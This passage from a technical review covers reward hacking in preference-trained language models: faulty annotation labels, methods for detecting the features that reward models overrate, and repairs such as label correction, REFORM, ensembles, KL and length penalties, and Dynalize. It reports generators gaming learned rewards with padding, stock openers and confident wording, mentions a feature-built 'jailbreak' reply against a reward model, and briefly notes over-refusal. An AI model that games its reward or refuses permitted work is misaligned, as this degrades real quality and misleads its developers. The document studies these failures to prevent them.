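These few features gave about two-thirds as much improvement over guessing as a fine-tuned reward model, averaged over seven data sets. Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices in writing, and 60.4% of their explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. This supports the feature descriptions, but Movva and colleagues do not claim that the features caused the choices.

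Using the method, the researchers found that refusing a request lowered a reply's chance of winning in Chatbot Arena by 31 percentage points. They read the comparisons where the refusal feature was strongest and found that voters had often rejected a proper refusal in favour of an unsafe reply. Reversing the labels on 1,000 such comparisons raised a reward model's accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing gives 25%, and did not measurably reduce its performance on other questions. For developers who want a safe chatbot, the original labels were wrong in a consistent direction, even if they matched the voters' preferences.

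A similar number from Community Alignment seems to have a different cause. Mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a reply's chance of winning by 34 points. Three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so a general dislike of environmental concerns is unlikely to explain the drop. The examples suggest that replies often brought up sustainability when it was irrelevant. If so, the labels were probably correct, but a reward model could still learn to penalise the topic where it is relevant. Both markers came from the same regression, and only reading the replies showed which labels to doubt.

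Sparse autoencoders can also reveal features inside a reward model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model that converts a language model's internal activations into features and adds these up to produce its score, so the developers can trace a score to particular features. GPT-4o described each feature after reading texts that activated it. Features that accompanied human approval included structured calculation or programming, and attention to ethical questions. However, GPT-4o's descriptions could be wrong, and a feature's weight does not show whether the feature deserves a reward.

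*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies sparse autoencoders to a model with 7 billion parameters that scores replies according to human preferences. It looks for the features most responsible for raising and lowering the score, then uses them in a handwritten "jailbreak" reply. This is a simple causal test, because a feature that merely accompanies high scores may not raise a reply's score when added to it.

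### Testing causes by editing the text

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates such a test for text classifiers. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes superficial patterns. It writes each pattern as short code that returns true or false for any text, for example by checking for a certain word. Statistical tests keep the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. The researchers then check whether the classifier predicts that label too often when the pattern is present but that label is wrong for the text. For patterns that pass, GPT-4o removes the pattern from real examples while trying to preserve their meaning, and another language model checks the edits. If the classifier becomes less likely to predict the associated label, the researchers conclude that it relied on the pattern.

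The main test used a task in which a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The search found ten patterns, including words shared by the two sentences and negation in the second. The editing test confirmed that nine of them affected BERT, a small language model, and that six affected its successor, RoBERTa. One pattern raised the odds of a contradiction label about tenfold but affected neither model. In a test on film reviews, removing words associated with positive or negative opinions while preserving the opinion had no significant effect for any of the 13 patterns tested. A strong correlation between a pattern and a label therefore doesn't prove that a model exploits the pattern.

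Ravuru and Srivastava also searched RewardBench 2, but they had no reward model to test there, so those results are only correlations. On safety questions, the strongest pattern was an apologetic refusal, with an odds ratio of 161. Such a refusal may well be the right answer to a dangerous request. On questions about staying focused, length and formatting were associated with rejected replies. On questions with precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns survived. The search can miss anything that a simple expression cannot detect, which probably includes much flattery and unjustified confidence. The edits may also change several patterns at once, so the measured effect can exaggerate the importance of any one.

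In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe behaviours in ordinary language instead, and test them on reward models. Their explainer, a language model with 4 to 12 billion parameters, receives two replies that a reward model has scored and proposes behaviours that might account for the difference in score. A second language model adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring reply, which should raise its reward, and removes it from the higher-scoring reply, which should lower its reward. The explainer first learns from explanations written by GPT-4o. Further training favours proposals that passed both tests over ones that did not.

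On new pairs, 41 to 48% of the explanations from the best explainer for each of three reward models passed both tests, compared with 35 to 38% of GPT-4o's. Training on the test results therefore helped, but more than half of the explanations still failed. Some failures may come from poor edits rather than wrong explanations.

He and colleagues examined 50 pairs scored by one of these reward models and identified six behaviours that text generators might exploit: padding, polished wording, repeating the user's own details, bringing in neighbouring topics, sounding decisive, and attaching numbers to uncertainty. They used a language model to help decide which behaviours were superficial, which is a weakness because it may favour the same behaviours as the reward model. Attaching numbers to uncertainty, for instance, is useful when the numbers reflect evidence but misleading when they are made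 up.

The researchers then trained the reward model to reject worse replies that displayed these behaviours, as Bharadwaj and colleagues had done for their chosen features. Its score on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to superficial features, rose from 70.2 to 78.7. An equal amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so most of the improvement did not depend on having found the six behaviours.

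Editing replies and rescoring them shows which features raise a reward model's scores, but not why. To attribute this to annotation errors, an auditor still has to check the labels and show that they are wrong.

### Watching the generator during training

Some markers become noticeable only once a generator starts to use them. Before training, developers can set aside some prompts and record how often the starting model uses each marker in its answers. They can then repeat the count at regular intervals during training, with the same prompts and sampling settings. The planted markers in Wang and colleagues' experiment often spread within 100 steps, so occasional checks could come too late.

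A reasonable place to start is a list of traits that annotators are known to favour, but the list should come from the project's own data. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measures how strongly human comparisons favour chosen traits, and a positive score means annotators prefer the trait. Verbosity scored 0.34, 0.26 and 0.16 in three collections. Politeness scored about 0.15 in two of them but only 0.01 in data from a public chatbot arena. Tracking every word as well would catch markers that nobody listed, such as "goblin".

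Detecting a change in how often a rare marker appears requires a large sample. Suppose a word appears in 1% of the starting model's answers and 2% of the current generator's. With 1,000 answers from each, the counts would be about 10 and 20, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance. With 10,000 from each, they would be about 100 and 200, a difference that would almost never arise by chance. Developers who track thousands of words also need a stricter threshold, because a test with a 5% false alarm rate would flag about 50 of every 1,000 words whose frequency hadn't changed.

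When a marker becomes more common, developers can compare the rewards of answers with and without it for the same prompt, as OpenAI did in its goblin investigation. If the marked answers consistently receive higher rewards, the reward is a likely cause. Otherwise, the marker may have spread from another part of training. A starting model trained on reused outputs may already use the marker often, so developers should also compare its answers with older models' outputs or text written by people.

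Counting a marker cannot establish whether it is harmful, so people have to read the answers. They should pay most attention to the highest-scoring ones, because training makes similar answers more common. If 5% of these answers share a fault, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one example. Developers should choose reviewers other than the annotators whose labels trained the reward model, because those annotators might approve of the fault again. Reviewers should see many answers together so that repetition stands out.

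### An audit of the negotiation data

Suppose the developers of the negotiation model have the 1,000 ratings but do not know which are wrong. They first group the replies by length. Annotators rated all 50 long replies effective, but only 380 of the 950 short ones, or 40%. This could mean that annotators overrate long replies, or that people who write long replies negotiate better.

The developers ask trusted reviewers to rate all 50 long replies and 200 randomly chosen short ones. A random sample of 100 from the whole collection would contain only about five long replies, too few to reveal much. The reviewers have plenty of time, do not see the original ratings and receive the replies in mixed order. They can still see how long each reply is, so the developers ask them to name the argument or offer that makes it effective.

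Suppose the reviewers make random mistakes on 5% of replies. The expected results are then roughly as follows.

| Group | Original rating | Replies reviewed | Reviewers disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Effective | 50 | 30 (60%) |
| Long | Ineffective | 0 | – |
| Short | Effective | 80 | 4 (5%) |
| Short | Ineffective | 120 | 6 (5%) |

Annotators rated no long reply ineffective, so reviewers who disagreed about one could only change "effective" to "ineffective". The direction of these disagreements can therefore mislead, and the fair comparison is between long and short replies that received the same rating. Reviewers reject the "effective" rating for 60% of the long replies that received it and 5% of the short ones. Among short replies, the disagreements run in both directions at the same rate, as expected if the mistakes are random. If reviewers had rejected the ratings of only about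 5% of the long replies, the original ratings would have been mostly right and the link between length and quality would have been real in this sample.

The developers now know that the ratings of long replies are unreliable, but something that accompanies length, such as a formal tone, might have misled the annotators, rather than length itself. The developers therefore lengthen 60 short replies that both annotators and reviewers rated ineffective, without adding arguments or changing the tone. The original annotators rate the short and long versions in separate batches, and the reward model scores both.

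If the annotators accept the padded versions and the reward model scores them highly, length probably misled the annotators and the reward model learned their mistake. If the annotators reject the padded versions but the reward model still scores them highly, the developers need to look for other causes as well, such as a coverage gap. If neither rates the padded versions highly, length was probably not the marker, and the developers should repeat the test with tone or another feature that the long replies share.

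Finally, the developers check whether the error would affect a generator's output. For each of several hundred new prompts, they draw N replies and keep the one that the reward model scores highest. Suppose 5% of the generator's replies are long, and the reward model gives every long reply a score of 1 and every short reply, good or bad, a score of 0.4. The developers will then keep a long reply whenever at least one of the N replies is long.

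| Replies drawn (N) | Long replies selected | Average reward | Effective according to reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.43 | 40% |
| 4 | 19% | 0.51 | 40% |
| 16 | 56% | 0.74 | 40% |
| 64 | 96% | 0.98 | 40% |

The reward more than doubles while the share of effective replies stays the same, so selection is exploiting the reward even though the generator has not changed. If reviewers had found that the selected replies were improving, the reward model would have been recognising some real quality despite the faulty labels. But best-of-N can select only from what the generator already writes, whereas reinforcement learning may lead the generator to write long nonsense that did not appear in the sample. Lamparth and colleagues proved that scores on fixed test data cannot always show whether a repair will help, so the developers also need reviewers to read what the generator writes after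 correcting the labels and retraining it.

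## Experiments in repairing the labels, the reward or the training

If wrong labels cause a generator to exploit its reward, correcting the labels and retraining should reduce the exploitation, so repairing labels also tests whether they are the cause. Changing the reward or the training procedure is a weaker test of this, because it can suppress a behavior whatever its cause. For example, a length penalty shortens answers whether or not annotators overrated long ones.

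### Correcting and deleting labels

Developers who find wrong labels can correct or delete them, and the results can be very different. In the negotiation data, annotators rated all 50 long replies effective, although only 20 were. If the developers correct the 30 wrong ratings, 40% of the long replies count as effective, the same as for short replies, and length no longer predicts the rating. If they delete those 30 replies instead, 20 long replies remain, all of them effective. Every remaining label is correct, but the deletion has left an accidental correlation between length and rating, so the reward model can still learn to prefer long replies.

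Neither method would work for the Sudoku data. Only mislabelled grids ended in 7, so deleting them would leave no examples with that ending. Marking them invalid would teach the reward model to reject every grid that ends in 7, including valid ones. The developers would have to add new grids ending in 7, both valid and invalid, with correct labels.

Correcting only some of the wrong labels can also have little effect. When 40% of comparisons follow the rule "longer wins", long replies have a reward advantage of 0.85. If reviewers find half of these comparisons and judge them again on the merits, the advantage falls to 0.41. At β = 1, the share of long replies at the optimum then drops from 37% to 27%, not far from the original 20%. At β = 0.1, it drops only from 99.9% to 94%. An experiment with strong optimisation could therefore show almost no improvement even if wrong labels had caused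 the whole problem.

Min et al. and Movva et al. found that correcting labels made reward models more accurate on certain comparisons, but such gains do not reliably predict what a generator will do. Wen et al. (2025), cited by Lamparth et al., trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise and optimised a generator against each. More accurate reward models tended to produce better generators, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO, but reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results.

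A repair can also help a generator when the reward model's usual accuracy score barely changes. Shen and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on additional data made of similar requests that need different answers. Its accuracy on ordinary comparisons changed by at most one percentage point, yet human raters found the resulting generator more useful (57.8% against 50.9%). This was a single run, and the new data did not correct any labels.

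A direct test would train one generator with the original labels, a second after reviewers corrected the errors linked to the marker, and a third after they instead corrected an equal number of unrelated errors. If the marker became rarer only in the second generator's text, cleaner data in general could not explain the change.

### Rating the generator's newest outputs

Pang and colleagues also mention repairing the reward by continuing to collect annotations as the generator changes. This can work even if nobody corrects the old labels. Suppose training on the negotiation data has raised the share of long replies from 5% to 95%, while 40% of replies of either length are still effective. The developers collect 1,000 new outputs, 950 of them long, and careful annotators rate 380 of the long ones effective. Across both rounds, 430 of the 1,000 long replies now have a good rating, compared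 with 400 of the 1,000 short ones. Length has almost no advantage now because the new outputs include many bad long replies, which were rare in the original data.

If the annotators keep using their shortcut, they rate all 950 long replies effective. That adds 570 wrong labels, compared with 30 in the first round, and the reward model's predictions still match all of them. This may have happened with the summarisers of 2019, whose annotators rated recent outputs throughout training and kept choosing copied sentences.

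Repeated annotation is also expensive. Annotators in *PRIMEAPE* spent 12 minutes per pair. At that rate, 1,000 comparisons take 200 hours, and developers need new comparisons each time the generator drifts. Faster annotation would save money, but haste is one of the suspected causes of the shortcut. Developers would spend less if they had other reviewers recheck a small sample from every round before buying more labels with the same mistake.

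### Searching for failures before training

Developers can look for loopholes in a reward model before a generator exploits them. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) describes REFORM, a method that uses the reward model to search for its own mistakes.

To find bad replies with high rewards, REFORM uses a generator trained on reversed preferences, which tends to write what annotators would reject. At each position, the generator proposes its most likely next tokens, and REFORM chooses among them, favoring high scores from the reward model and using another term meant to keep the text fluent. To find good replies with low rewards, REFORM uses a generator trained on the original preferences and favors low scores instead. The search is approximate because the reward model learned to judge complete replies but has to score unfinished ones.

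Pathmanathan and Huang apply this search to the 5% of training comparisons that the reward model fits best, because earlier work suggested that these have the most influence. They keep a new bad reply only if it scores above the original good one, and a new good reply only if it scores below the original bad one. They then add these pairs to the training data, with the good reply ranked above the bad one, and retrain the reward model.

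The researchers tested REFORM with 7-billion-parameter reward models on HH-RLHF and on BeaverTails, a collection of safety comparisons. The test replies contained padding, or harmful words that the researchers had repeated, misspelled or capitalized. On average, these changes reduced the accuracy of the retrained reward models less than that of ordinary ones. The researchers also report that the repair preserved the quality of text produced with best-of-N, PPO and DPO, which is a weaker result than preventing reward exploitation.

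REFORM relies on the original labels to decide which replies are good. If annotators prefer long nonsense, a generator trained on their preferences will supply it as examples of good text, and retraining may strengthen the error. The comparisons that the reward model fits best may be the ones annotators decided by length. The method is therefore better suited to coverage gaps than to systematic annotation errors. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest having people rate the generated replies in a further round. This would add the outside information that the method lacks, provided the new raters did not take the same shortcut as the original annotators.

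### Why reward models agree on a mistake

Developers can also combine several reward models, hoping that each makes different mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?* with T5, a family of Google language models. They pretrained five models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times per task. On held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, the 25 largest reward models were similarly accurate, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs chose the best of 16 outputs, they disagreed more than half the time.

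With best-of-N, summaries chosen by the average score of five separately pretrained reward models beat the starting generator's summaries 90% of the time. The figure was 87.3% when the five models shared the same pretraining, and 85.3% for a typical single model. Reinforcement learning also led to less exploitation when it used the separately pretrained group.

Some undesirable patterns still spread. On a task that rewarded helpful replies, the share of replies formatted as lists rose to about 50%, both for the group and for three of its five members. Summaries doubled in length and contained longer passages copied from the source. When the reward measured factual consistency instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. The AgreeSum generator similarly shortened its summaries, to two tokens.

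Comparing these habits with the labels suggests more than one cause. Only about 8% of replies in the helpfulness data were lists, and the rate was about the same for preferred and rejected replies, so a preference for lists in the labels is an unlikely cause. Annotators had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and training greatly amplified both. (Whether they were wrong to do so is a separate question, as the earlier experiments on these summaries showed.)

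Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that as training moves the generator away from the labelled data, all the reward models can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. A shared annotation error can mislead them all without any extrapolation. If five reward models all learn from the same comparisons to give long replies 0.85 more reward, averaging their scores leaves that advantage at 0.85. Subtracting the standard deviation of the five scores, a common way to penalise disagreement, does not help because the models agree.

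The choice of evaluator can also hide such errors. The win rates above come from a larger T5 reward model trained on the same comparisons. PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those comparisons, detected more exploitation after reinforcement learning.

Later work has mostly tried to make groups of reward models more varied or need less computation. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists several approaches, including one network with several output layers, small trainable add-ons to a shared network, and averaging the parameters of models trained under different conditions. Other designs divide the work among specialised subnetworks. All of these may reduce errors that vary from one model to another, but there is no reason to expect them to remove a shared annotation error if every part learns from the same mislabelled comparisons. Training models on labels from different annotators could help more, if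 the annotators do not all rely on the same shortcut.

### What a larger β can and cannot do

Raising the KL coefficient β leaves the reward unchanged but limits how far the generator can move from its starting model to increase that reward. The KL penalty grows with this distance until it offsets any further gain in reward. Exploitation therefore develops more slowly and stops earlier.

For a reward gap of 0.85, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of a long reply by about 4,800 at β = 0.1. Doubling β to 0.2 reduces this factor to its square root, 69. At β = 1 it is 2.3. The factor approaches 1 as β grows but never reaches it, because long replies still receive a higher reward.

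A larger β also limits real improvement. Suppose the reward model correctly gives clear arguments an advantage of 0.85 too. If clarity and length vary independently, training multiplies the odds of both by the same factor at any β. Changing β therefore strengthens or weakens both effects together, and cannot make the generator prefer clarity to length. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that developers want the generator to move away from its starting model when the reward is right.

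A middle value of β is often useful, but it can't be found from the learned reward, because the reward at the optimum only falls as β rises. Choosing β well requires a separate measure of true quality. Even then, a large β may not be enough, as with the repetitive German-to-English translations in Pang and colleagues' experiment.

### A length penalty that made answers worse

A penalty on one suspect feature is more selective. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest such penalty on agreement. Lamparth and colleagues tested a simpler penalty on length. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and subtracted λ from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer. They trained four copies for each of three values of λ, with β = 0.02 throughout.

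| Measure | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open questions | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Average gap between confidence and accuracy | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

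The penalty shortened answers as intended and did not affect multiple-choice accuracy. But at λ = 8, the model answered far fewer open questions correctly, while its stated confidence rose slightly and predicted correctness less well. The effects at λ = 4 were too small to be clear with four runs. Sycophancy, measured by how often the model changed its answer when a user questioned it, did not change significantly.

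Lamparth and colleagues call this "reward bias substitution", because removing the advantage of one useless feature can make another more attractive. Reward models tend to score confident answers highly and to mark down correct answers that express doubt. Expressing doubt takes words, so a length penalty encourages the generator to leave it out. Hosking and colleagues observed that annotators favor confident wording. This preference could have contributed to such a bias, but the experiment did not examine the reward model's training labels.

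The explanation is plausible but unproven, because the researchers did not measure whether confidence earned more reward after the penalty. Stated confidence rose by only four percentage points, while accuracy on open questions fell by 15, so something else may also have contributed. The loss is itself uncertain, with a 95% interval for the final score of 29% to 52%. The experiment covers one generator, one reward model and one collection of prompts, and a single language model graded the open answers.

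According to Lamparth and colleagues, Miao and colleagues (2025) applied a similar penalty to three other models. Quality still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was that the models refused too many requests out of caution. These results came from examples rather than a comparison with unpenalised runs, so the penalty may not have caused the refusals.

### How to test a repair

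A length correction can appear to work on a fixed set of answers and still fail when a reward model is used to choose among new ones. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a correction by Huang and colleagues (2025), which estimates how reward changes with length and subtracts the trend. Over a standard set of prompts, it reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N and reinforcement learning compare answers to the same prompt, and in those comparisons the correction made all four of the newer reward models favour shorter answers. For three of them, this bias was stronger than their original length bias in either direction. On mathematics problems, all four favoured longer answers more strongly than before, and best-of-N accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one reward model. A different correction improved quality for four of the five reward models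 tested.

The researchers' proof about fixed test data, described earlier, explains why more elaborate benchmarks of the same kind cannot solve this problem. They also prove that developers can tell the possible outcomes apart if they can measure true quality and the relevant useless features in the outputs of generators trained before and after the repair.

| True quality after the repair | Other useless features unchanged | Another useless feature changed |
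|---|---|---|
| Higher | Successful repair | Improvement, with a displaced bias |
| Unchanged | No visible effect | Displaced bias |
| Lower | Overcorrection | Harmful displaced bias |

In the recommended test, developers apply best-of-N or a short period of reinforcement learning to the same starting generator, once with the original reward and once with the repaired one. They compare the outputs for quality and for features that the repair did not target, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Because a successful repair for one generator may fail for another, they repeat the comparison with a generator from a different model family.

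A repair often changes the spread of reward scores, which has the same effect as changing β, so developers should report the spread before and after. If quality falls after the repair, they can try applying only part of the correction. If a smaller correction improves quality, that suggests the full one was too large. If no partial correction helps, the feature probably carried real information about quality.

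This comparison also works for corrected labels, since it needs only the outputs of the two generators. Its main difficulty is measuring true quality. Annotators who share the original error cannot measure it, and neither can a judge model trained to imitate them. The comparison also cannot rule out side effects that nobody measured.

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on repairing biased rewards or preference training. None reported enough evidence to establish success by this standard, though some of the repairs may work well. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, although two of those failures appeared only in the researchers' own tests of the methods. Another 12 reported better outputs but did not measure enough other features to rule out that the bias had moved to one of them. The remaining 13 did not measure how the repair affected the quality of a generator's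 outputs.

### Penalties that change during training

If suppressing one habit encourages another, developers could keep finding and penalising new ones. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes Dynalize, a method that automates this. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 recent replies and looks for bad habits among those with above-average rewards. It can add one habit at a time to a list of penalties. A second language model checks every new reply against the list, and each habit it finds lowers the reward by 0.5. A penalty leaves the list when the sampled replies no longer trigger it.

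The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on two tasks, counselling patients and writing short stories. The counselling reward model was trained on preferences based on clinical psychologists' annotations, and the story reward model on readers' preferences. A separate language-model judge scored the generators' outputs on a public benchmark for each task.

| Task and reward | Best score during training | Final score |
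|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories, with evolving penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Counselling scores run from 1 to 6 and story scores from 0 to 100. Without penalties, the learned reward kept rising as the benchmark scores fell. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and by the end nearly every story contained the word "galactic". With penalties, "Okay" spread just as quickly until a penalty for it was added. The model that proposed the penalties also judged the benchmarks, which could have favoured the method, but the advantage in counselling was the same with two other judge models.

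People could not do all of this checking. Each run produced about 102,000 replies, and at four minutes each, reading them would take more than 6,800 hours. Reading only the 1,300 or so replies used to propose penalties would take around 85 hours. A company could therefore have experts propose the penalties and leave the routine checks to a model.

The penalties may have side effects. Two of the 20 penalties in the counselling run targeted hedged wording, and Lamparth and colleagues suspect that their length penalty also discouraged it. The counselling benchmark rates clinical accuracy and communication but does not score overconfidence separately, so a shift towards overconfidence could go unnoticed.

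### A retrained reward model that failed again

Baldo and colleagues then tried to repair the counselling reward model. They used replies from earlier training to build about 15,000 new comparisons. In each one, the rejected reply showed at least one of the discovered habits, while the preferred reply showed none and had scored in roughly the top quarter under the old reward model. They added these to the roughly 30,000 original comparisons and trained a new reward model.

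A generator trained with the new reward model exploited it too. Its benchmark score rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. Accuracy on test comparisons did not reveal the problem, since it was nearly the same for the old reward model (78.48%) and the new one (78.61%). The researchers describe the generator's new habits as mostly different from the old ones and conclude that a generator is likely to find other weaknesses after developers correct specific biases.

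However, some of the habits were not new. Both lists include asking several questions at once, repeating the patient's words before a question, offering a choice of answers, and lecturing the patient on why a symptom or topic matters. The retraining may therefore have failed to remove some of the original biases.

The original labels stayed in the data and outnumbered the new comparisons two to one, so the reward model could still have learned from any errors in them. The old reward model also helped choose the preferred replies. Some of these replies may have scored well because of a habit nobody had discovered, in which case the new data would have taught the reward model to favour that habit. Similar methods by Bharadwaj and colleagues and in *RewardExplainer* also added comparisons against chosen features without correcting the original labels.

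The new habits suggest that the original labels were not the only problem. A generator can write replies unlike any the psychologists rated, and the reward model may misjudge them even if every label is correct. Some habits are also harmless in a single reply, so a psychologist who preferred one answer beginning with "Okay" may not have made a mistake, just as someone could reasonably like one joke about goblins.

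The experiment never corrected an original label, so it leaves open what role annotation errors played. The researchers could measure that role by having clinicians rejudge the original comparisons in which a reply showed one of the recurring habits, then retraining with those corrections alone. If the clinicians mostly confirmed the old labels, the cause would have to be something else, perhaps the kinds of reply missing from the original data.
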